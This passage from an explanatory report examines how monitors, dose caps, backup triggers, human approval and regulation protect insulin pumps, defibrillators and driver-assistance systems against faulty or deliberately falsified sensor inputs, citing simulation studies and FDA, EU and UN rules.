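A monitor can also check each command against the patient's current condition. Zhou and colleagues designed a context-aware monitor with 12 rules that specify when a change in insulin would be unsafe. One rule forbids reducing insulin when glucose is above target and rising while the insulin still active in the body is low and falling. The team learned the rules' exact thresholds for each patient from simulated faults. In the three patients they report, the monitor missed 2% or less of hazards with these thresholds, but between 21% and 28% with thresholds learned from other patients.

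The monitor gave about two hours' warning on average. It rarely missed a hazard, but it raised a false alarm in 10% to 12% of the runs that contained none. Preventing hazards was harder than detecting them, partly because a pump can add insulin but can't remove it, so a correct warning may come too late to undo an overdose. The monitor prevented 54% of the hazards and caused eight new ones through unnecessary corrections. A decision tree, a standard machine-learning method, gave even earlier warnings but prevented only 40.3% and caused 227 new ones.

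*KnowSafe*, by some of the same researchers, plans further ahead. Two neural networks forecast the patient's condition, one over the next 30 minutes and the other over two hours. If either forecast enters the unsafe range, a planning program computes a path back to safe glucose levels, and a third network generates the insulin commands to follow it. The team trained the networks to follow medical rules as well as fit the data.

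In 6,545 simulations that would otherwise have become hazardous, KnowSafe prevented 92.8% of the hazards. A version that used only rules prevented 50.9%, and one that used only data prevented 52.7%. The earlier monitor's 54% isn't comparable, because *KnowSafe* counts any glucose value outside 70 to 180 mg/dL as a hazard and the earlier study used a different measure of risk. KnowSafe intervened in 5.4% of 11,095 harmless simulations and caused no new hazards. Another neural network prevented 85.4% of hazards but intervened in 96.9% of the harmless simulations and made 21.3% of them hazardous.

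KnowSafe gets better results but is more complex. The Simplex argument depends on a backup that engineers can fully check, and KnowSafe's three neural networks are much harder to check than 12 rules. The team also trained and tested the networks on the same types of simulated fault, so the 92.8% might be lower under an unfamiliar attack.

Both studies altered glucose values as well as insulin commands, which GlucOS's developers didn't do. But the alterations reached only the controller. The researchers assumed the monitor received true readings, either because the fault arose inside the controller or because a separate detector had caught the false data. The main results therefore show what a monitor can do when it receives true readings and the controller doesn't.

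*KnowSafe* includes one test in which the sensor itself is compromised. An anomaly detector watched the readings, and after an alarm the software estimated the patient's true glucose from earlier trusted data. The share of hazards prevented fell only from 92.8% to 88.7%, but the share of runs in which glucose dropped too low, the more urgent type of harm, rose from 0.7% to 3.5%. The detector had caught every simulated attack at a suitable setting, so the test doesn't cover false readings that go unnoticed.

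### A cap can't supply a missing treatment

Caps work much better against wrongly triggered responses than against wrongly withheld ones, because an upper limit can't restart a stopped pump or make a defibrillator deliver a shock. This weakness is tolerable for insulin because an overdose is usually more urgent than a shortfall. In simulations by Zhou and colleagues, OpenAPS could often make up for missing insulin once a fault had ended, while excess insulin kept lowering glucose. Priorities differ for a defibrillator. Limiting the number of shocks would spare some patients a series of unnecessary ones, but it could also leave a patient untreated if a lethal rhythm kept returning.

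Limits on braking make false stops gentler, but they have a similar drawback because they also apply in real emergencies. OpenPilot blocks commands to brake harder than 3.5 m/s² or accelerate faster than 2 m/s². The simulated car described earlier ran some of its stop signs when braking at 3.4 m/s², almost the same as OpenPilot's braking limit.

One remedy is a minimum level of treatment. GlucOS limits how far the dose can go above or below the reactive model's, so a model that gave too little insulin did limited harm in the simulations. But that minimum also depends on the sensor. When sensor readings are doubtful, a pump could instead continue at the user's programmed background rate, although even background insulin is dangerous if glucose is already low. *KnowSafe* criticises designs that shut the pump off under attack, because they interrupt treatment. GlucOS's developers, whose own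 system sometimes stops delivery, likewise warn that stopping can be dangerous when glucose is high and little insulin remains in the body.

A defibrillator has no equivalent of a background dose, so it needs a backup trigger, a second way to detect the emergency that can start the response by itself. Suppose two independent detectors each miss 10% of emergencies and raise a false alarm in 1% of harmless cases. If either can trigger the response, the system misses only 1% of emergencies, but its false alarm rate nearly doubles, to about 2%. If an attacker completely blinds one detector, the system misses 10% of emergencies, whereas a system with only that detector would miss all of them. The backup doesn't help against an attacker who can reach both detectors.

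In *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*, Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025) used a driving simulator to measure the value of an independent trigger. OpenPilot drove a car at 50 mph towards slower traffic. The team altered the outputs of OpenPilot's perception model to match errors that earlier studies had obtained with printed or projected patterns. Some attacks falsified the distance to the car ahead, some the curve of the road, and some both. Every attack caused an accident when no safeguard was active.

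| Safeguard | Accidents prevented, false distance | Accidents prevented, false curve | Accidents prevented, both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking on the falsified data | 19.2% | 40.0% | 25.8% |
| Emergency braking on an independent sensor | 100% | 40.8% | 41.7% |
| Driver alone | 40.0% | 48.3% | 69.2% |
| Driver and fixed command limits | 45.0% | 45.8% | 38.3% |
| Driver, fixed limits and independent braking | 100% | 53.3% | 51.7% |

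When the false distance kept the car from slowing down, the same emergency braking rule prevented every accident if it had its own sensor and fewer than a fifth if it used the falsified data. The independent sensor made little difference when the attack affected steering, because braking does little for a car that is leaving its lane. A backup therefore has to trigger the response that the attack suppresses.

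More safeguards didn't always prevent more accidents. Against the combined attack, the driver alone prevented more accidents than the driver with both other safeguards. Chen and colleagues attribute this to emergency braking, which overrode the driver's steering. Emergency braking can't be the whole explanation, though, because a driver with fixed limits and no emergency braking prevented even fewer accidents. Whatever the cause, engineers have to test safeguards together as well as one at a time.

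The team also gave a trained neural network accurate data and let it take over from OpenPilot during an attack. Under the false-distance attack, the network prevented almost all collisions with the car ahead, but the car left its lane or hit a vehicle beside it in 65.8% of runs. A backup with a good sensor can still drive unsafely, which is one reason why Simplex calls for a backup simple enough to verify.

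### When there is time to ask a person

A person can approve an action in advance, take over when the machine falls back to manual control, or respond to an alarm. Each role takes time, and the time available varies widely. In the simulations by Zhou and colleagues, glucose took about three hours on average to reach a hazardous level after a fault began. A driver at 50 mph with a reaction time of 2.5 seconds, the average that Chen and colleagues assumed, travels 56 metres before reacting. There is no time for a person to approve a defibrillator's shock.

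Faster reactions helped the simulated driver most when the attack affected steering. The driver prevented 77.5% of those accidents with a one-second reaction time and 40% with a 3.5-second reaction time. When the attack created false distances, the driver prevented 53.3% and 41.7% of accidents at the same two reaction times. Real drivers would probably prevent fewer accidents, because the simulated driver always noticed the danger and always reacted after the set time.

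Approval works best for large, infrequent actions that a person can check independently. Someone about to receive a large dose of insulin before a meal can look at the food and do a finger-prick test, but can't reasonably review a small adjustment every five minutes, day and night. A system could ask for approval only for unusually large doses, so that requests are rare enough for the person to consider each one, and rely on fixed limits for the rest.

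But requiring approval protects only against actions that the system proposes. If a false reading hides the need for insulin, the app recommends nothing. Requiring approval can even block a needed response when the user is asleep or has left the phone in another room. The user therefore needs an alarm for missed treatment, preferably one that doesn't depend on the same reading.

GlucOS fits a straight line to the last 20 minutes of glucose readings and warns the user if the line will reach a low value within 15 minutes. Six students with diabetes used these warnings for two months, in addition to their existing alarms. Their average time with low glucose fell from 2.7% to 1.6%, and it fell for all six. The study had no comparison group and didn't test any attacks, and the warnings would fail if the readings were false.

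Five of the six students changed the alarm settings to suit themselves. The warnings originally came from a separate app that needed an internet connection, and one user stopped receiving them on a canoeing trip. The developers then moved the warnings into the trusted core, which made the core more complicated but let the alarm work offline.

Handing control to a person is also harder after a long period of automatic operation. The FDA guidance warns that users may monitor a reliable machine less carefully, lose track of the patient's condition and forget how to make the decisions themselves. It defines a fallback mode as the state a device enters when it detects a fault and stops operating automatically, and it advises manufacturers to make the current mode clear to the user. If a pump switches to manual dosing overnight, this limits the pump's own errors, but the patient's safety depends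 on the alarm waking someone who remembers how to calculate a dose.

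## What makers must show before such a system is used

Caps, monitors and alarms depend on conditions that patients and drivers can't check, so the maker has to show that those conditions hold. Engineers call the result a safety case, which is a structured argument with evidence that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use.

The maker's safety case should list the attacks it covers and include tests of the whole loop, from sensing to response, under those attacks. It should give separate figures for wrongly triggered and wrongly withheld responses, describe the worst credible consequence, and explain how the maker will monitor and update the system once it is in use.

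### Why accuracy under attack is not enough

A classifier's overall accuracy does not show which kind of error an attack causes. Suppose a maker tests a defibrillator's classifier on 1,000 stretches of heart signal, ten of which contain a lethal rhythm. An attack that hides all ten could leave every patient who needs a shock untreated, while an attack that makes ten harmless stretches look lethal could cause needless shocks. In both cases, the classifier is still 99% accurate if it labels the other 990 stretches correctly.

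Accuracy also leaves out everything that happens between the classifier's output and the physical action, so a harmless attack can look worse than a dangerous one, as in the stop-sign simulations. Accuracy measured under attack applies only to the attacks the maker tried.

### Naming the attacker

In *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA recommends that makers submit a threat model with its assumptions stated. It suggests treating hospital networks as hostile and assuming that an adversary can alter, drop or replay messages on them. A closed-loop device needs similar statements about its sensor, including whether an attacker can change the scene, disturb the electronics or write false values into the data, and whether the attacker knows about the anomaly detector. A maker may leave out some of these attacks but should explain why. GlucOS's developers, for instance, state that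 they assume the glucose sensor is trustworthy.

Security also needs a different kind of risk estimate. Makers usually use past data to estimate how often a fault will occur, but the FDA considers this impossible for deliberate attacks and asks instead how easily someone could exploit a weakness. A software glitch that appears once a year may be tolerable until an attacker learns to trigger it continuously. The agency therefore recommends a security risk assessment separate from the safety assessment, and a check that protections against one type of risk don't create the other. This check should cover protections such as an anomaly detector that can block a needed shock.

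Makers may need to provide different evidence for the same part when it is used in different systems. The FDA gives the example of a thermometer, which poses little cybersecurity risk by itself but more in a safety-critical control loop.

### Testing the loop and counting both harms

The FDA's 2023 guidance on closed-loop devices recommends tests with a patient, or a model of one, in the loop. The maker should run the tests on the finished device and cover foreseeable worst cases, such as sensor dropout, a failed actuator or the highest delivery rate. If a fallback mode needs someone to take over, the maker should also verify that users can do so. These tests mostly cover faults and ordinary variation. To cover attacks, a maker would have to add false readings chosen to cause harm.

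Makers should report wrongly withheld responses as a share of real emergencies, and wrongly triggered responses as a number per day of use or per thousand miles. Combining the two harms into one score could hide a problem like that of the seizure detector that raised constant false alarms under attack.

Showing that failures are rare takes many trials. If a device fails with probability p in each of n independent trials, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit for p of roughly 3/n, so a maker needs about 3,000 simulated emergencies without a miss to show, with 95% confidence, that the device misses fewer than one in 1,000. The result holds only for emergencies like those in the test. An attacker doesn't pick conditions at random, so the maker should report an attack test as the outcome of a named attack, not as the probability that the device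 will fail in use.

### The worst credible consequence

A fault in a shared online service could send false glucose readings to thousands of people. The FDA asks makers of connected devices to describe how they would prevent or respond to an attack that harms several patients at once. Its example is a set of bedside monitors that all restart together, leaving too few staff to watch every patient.

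To find the worst credible consequence, the maker has to trace how the false reading affects the safeguards as well as the controller. A safeguard that uses the falsified reading shouldn't count as protection. The analysis should also establish how soon the patient or driver could be seriously harmed.

### Monitoring and updates

The FDA recommends that makers track the share of known vulnerabilities they have fixed, how long each fix took, and how long it then took to reach devices in use. Different software versions can be in use at once, so their risks may differ.

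Its closed-loop guidance also recommends recording the system's variables, mode changes and human interventions, so that investigators can work out why a device failed. For sensor attacks, the log would need to keep some of the original signal, because investigators can't distinguish a real rhythm from radio interference if the record contains only "ventricular fibrillation detected, shock delivered". An update can also change which inputs fool the classifier, so the maker may have to repeat the loop tests after updating it.

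### Tracing hazards through connected equipment

Designers can look for dangerous false data before the device is finished. *Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices* (Mitra, Hallajiyan and colleagues, 2025) does this by representing the device, its sensors, the people involved and the treatment as a set of control loops. The analyst identifies an unsafe action, such as giving too much insulin, and works backwards to the false information that could cause it and the connected equipment that could supply that information. This can reveal a danger even when every component works as its maker intended.

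The team manually reviewed 15 devices with machine learning that the FDA had authorised. Five were for diabetes, three for cancer and two for eye disease, and the others included a heart-rhythm analyser and a system that monitors nerves during surgery. The team judged 11 of the 15 vulnerable to false data, with possible consequences ranging from loss of vision to death. It based this on published attacks on similar models and known weaknesses in connected equipment, and didn't attack the devices themselves. For seven of the 15, the type of machine learning was a best guess.

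Mitra and colleagues also searched the FDA's records of recalls and adverse events. They found more than 1,460 adverse event reports for devices with machine learning from 2015 to 2024, about 92% of them malfunctions and 7.8% injuries. About 61% of the reported problems involved poor or inaccurate inputs and readings, or false negatives. The list of the most common problems includes 103 false negatives but has no separate entry for false positives, so the records are a poor source for comparing the two. They also don't show how many of the problems, if any, involved an attacker.

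The recalls are clearer examples of security weaknesses. One, in the most serious class, concerned remote controllers for insulin pumps and affected more than 90,000 users. Another covered more than 64,000 pumps whose settings someone nearby might have been able to change wirelessly. Both weaknesses involved commands to the pump, so a review of glucose readings alone would have missed them.

Connected equipment makes this work harder because the maker may not control the final combination. Of seven automated insulin systems that the team lists, five include parts officially designed to work with other makers' products. A safety case for one glucose sensor may not hold for another. (According to Mitra and colleagues, none of the automated insulin systems on sale at the time used machine learning, although they expect some to adopt it.)

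### What SAMD found and what it could miss

Several of the same researchers have automated part of the analysis. Hallajiyan, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *SAMD*, describe a tool that reads a device's documents, lists the technologies in the device and its connected equipment, and searches a public database for known vulnerabilities. A language model then selects the ones that could let someone insert false data and outlines how this might harm a patient. Designers can use the output to choose safer equipment or add protection.

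The team tried SAMD on five FDA-cleared products: d-Nav, which recommends insulin doses, and software that measures bone density, detects diabetic eye disease, assesses embryos, and measures pulse and breathing from video. None is a complete automatic treatment system. SAMD found all 30 technologies named in the documents, retrieved 165 vulnerability records and marked 57 of them as relevant. The researchers checked these 57 by hand and confirmed 36 (63.2%). For d-Nav, the product closest to automatic treatment, they confirmed only four of nine.

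They also checked a random sample of 22 of the 108 records that SAMD had rejected and found none that it should have kept. This is reassuring but doesn't rule out a moderate number of misses. If 12 of the 108 had been relevant, a sample of 22 would have contained none of them about 5% of the time.

Two other language models judged SAMD's 36 scenarios, and a scenario counted as correct only if both accepted every step. The published accuracy of 95.3% gives each of the five products equal weight, though one had only one scenario. Overall, the judges accepted 32 of the 36 scenarios, or about 89%. All four failures were for the eye-disease software, which had the most scenarios. The judges checked whether the descriptions were consistent and plausible, but nobody tested the scenarios on a device, so Hallajiyan and colleagues still recommend a final human review.

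More serious gaps come from what SAMD doesn't search. It retrieves only the ten newest records for each technology, so it can miss an older, unfixed weakness. It also can't find technologies that the documents leave out. None of the five products' public documents described the firmware or the device's susceptibility to electromagnetic interference, the weakness behind the radio attacks on cardiac implants. Makers could supply this information. But a database of software vulnerabilities would still help little against an altered scene, because that attack doesn't require a software flaw.

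The team estimates that a manual analysis of the eye-disease software would take 5.5 hours, compared with about three minutes for SAMD. A designer could therefore repeat the SAMD search whenever the product or its connected equipment changes.

### Rules for medical devices

In its final but nonbinding guidance on closed-loop devices, the FDA asks makers to consider both too much and too little treatment, which covers responses wrongly triggered or withheld. The guidance lists cybersecurity threats as a hazard but doesn't set out a test for deliberately altered sensor inputs. Its only specific recommendation on machine learning is that makers describe the model and its training, and the FDA advises them to discuss their test plans with it. Parts of the guidance may apply to pacemakers and brain stimulators, but it doesn't cover the further issues that implants raise.

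The cybersecurity guidance comes closer to requiring evidence about deliberate manipulation. It is also non-binding, but a related law has applied since March 2023 to new submissions for "cyber devices", which contain software, can connect to the internet and have features that could be vulnerable to attack. Their makers must submit a plan for handling vulnerabilities and a list of software components, and must have processes that give reasonable assurance of security. Much of this concerns software and communications, so it offers little protection against false signals induced in a sensor.

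The FDA's January 2025 guidance on AI-enabled devices is a draft marked "Not for Implementation". It asks makers to keep test data separate from training data and generally to collect the two at different sites, which helps show that a model works for new patients. Mitra and colleagues report that the draft also lists model evasion among the security threats to AI. An FDA agenda places the final version on its B-list, the lower of two priority levels. Taylor (2026) reported in October, in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, that AI was among the agency's guidance priorities for the 2027 fiscal year.

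Article 15 of the EU's AI Act explicitly names adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model err. Makers of high-risk AI systems must, where appropriate, take measures to prevent, detect and respond to them. The article also requires suitable levels of accuracy and robustness, but it sets no separate limit on false activation. Because the measures are required only "where appropriate", much depends on technical standards and the bodies that assess products.

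The EU has postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as some AI in hiring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law. The Act as adopted puts medical devices in the later group. Cars come under separate vehicle legislation, so Article 15 doesn't apply to them directly.

### Rules for vehicles

US and UN rules on automatic braking require evidence about false activation. The US standard, as NHTSA issued it in 2024, makes automatic emergency braking compulsory on new cars and light trucks from September 2029. Two of its tests check that the car doesn't brake hard when it drives over a steel plate in the road or between two parked cars. In countries that have adopted it, UN Regulation 152 requires makers to show that a car's emergency braking avoids reacting when no collision is imminent. Neither rule requires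 tests with altered signs or false sensor signals.

UN Regulation 155, which covers cybersecurity, requires a maker to assess the risks to each type of vehicle, test its protections and keep monitoring for attacks after sale. The maker must consider threats that include interference with sensors, but the maker and the approval authority largely choose the tests. The United States has no equivalent binding standard. In voluntary guidance from 2022, NHTSA asks makers to consider altered road signs, false LiDAR and radar signals, blinded cameras and false positives in machine learning.

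| Rule | Legal force | Evidence about deliberate input manipulation | Evidence about false activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA closed-loop guidance | Final, not binding | Only as part of general cybersecurity | Recommended, as excess treatment |
| FDA cybersecurity guidance | Not binding, but supported by binding law for cyber devices | Recommended, mainly for software and communications | No separate figure |
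| FDA draft on AI-enabled devices | Draft | Names evasion as a threat | No separate limit |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Binding, but postponed for high-risk systems | Required where appropriate | No separate limit |
| US automatic braking standard | Binding from September 2029, as issued | Not required | Required, with two track tests |
| UN Regulation 152 | Binding where adopted | Not required | Required |
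| UN Regulation 155 | Binding where adopted | Required through risk assessment | Not required |
| NHTSA cybersecurity advice | Voluntary | Recommended | No test |

None of these rules clearly requires a maker to show how often a deliberately false input would trigger or suppress the physical response. A car could pass its braking tests and cybersecurity assessment without anyone measuring either rate.

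### The cost of asking for more

Industry groups worry that poorly designed requirements would keep useful products from patients. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI. RAPS's *GenAI*, an article from a professional society for regulatory specialists, reports more than 500 replies with conflicting advice. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that a regulatory system that is too strict or too lax could delay access to beneficial tools and discourage investment. The Chamber represents device makers, among others. Its letter isn't specifically about pumps or defibrillators, but the concern applies to them too.

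Delay can do harm. Suppose a new insulin system would prevent five serious events a year for every 1,000 users, and 100,000 people would use it. A six-month delay would then result in about 250 serious events that the system would have prevented. Extra testing would have to prevent at least as much harm over the product's life to justify that delay, and nobody has a reliable estimate of how many attacks there would be. Some protections, such as adversarial training, can also make a device worse in ordinary use.

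One reason for strict testing is that patients often can't find out whether a device's security was properly assessed. Mitra and colleagues found that for more than 65% of FDA-authorised devices with machine learning, the public summaries described no security assessment or an inadequate one. Makers may have done more than they published, and such assessments have become more common, but a patient choosing a device can't see unpublished work. Road users have even less choice, since the driver behind a car that brakes for a phantom obstacle never agreed to rely on that car's software.

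The two sides are closer on how much evidence different devices should need. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports judging a device by how independently it acts and how serious a wrong output would be. By that standard, a defibrillator that shocks without a person's approval needs much stronger evidence than an app that suggests a dose. The app still needs some evidence because people tend to trust automated advice.

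Tests of the whole loop are easier to justify than tests that matter only if someone attacks. For example, a bench test can show what a pump does when its blockage detector is wrong, which is useful whether the cause is an attacker or an ordinary fault, as in the Tandem Mobi recall. Makers could run such tests during development, when a design change is cheaper and needn't delay approval.

Monitoring after sale can replace some of the evidence about common faults, because many users will soon reveal them. It can't replace attack testing in the same way, because a device may work for years without being attacked, and that record would be little evidence of how it would respond to an attack.
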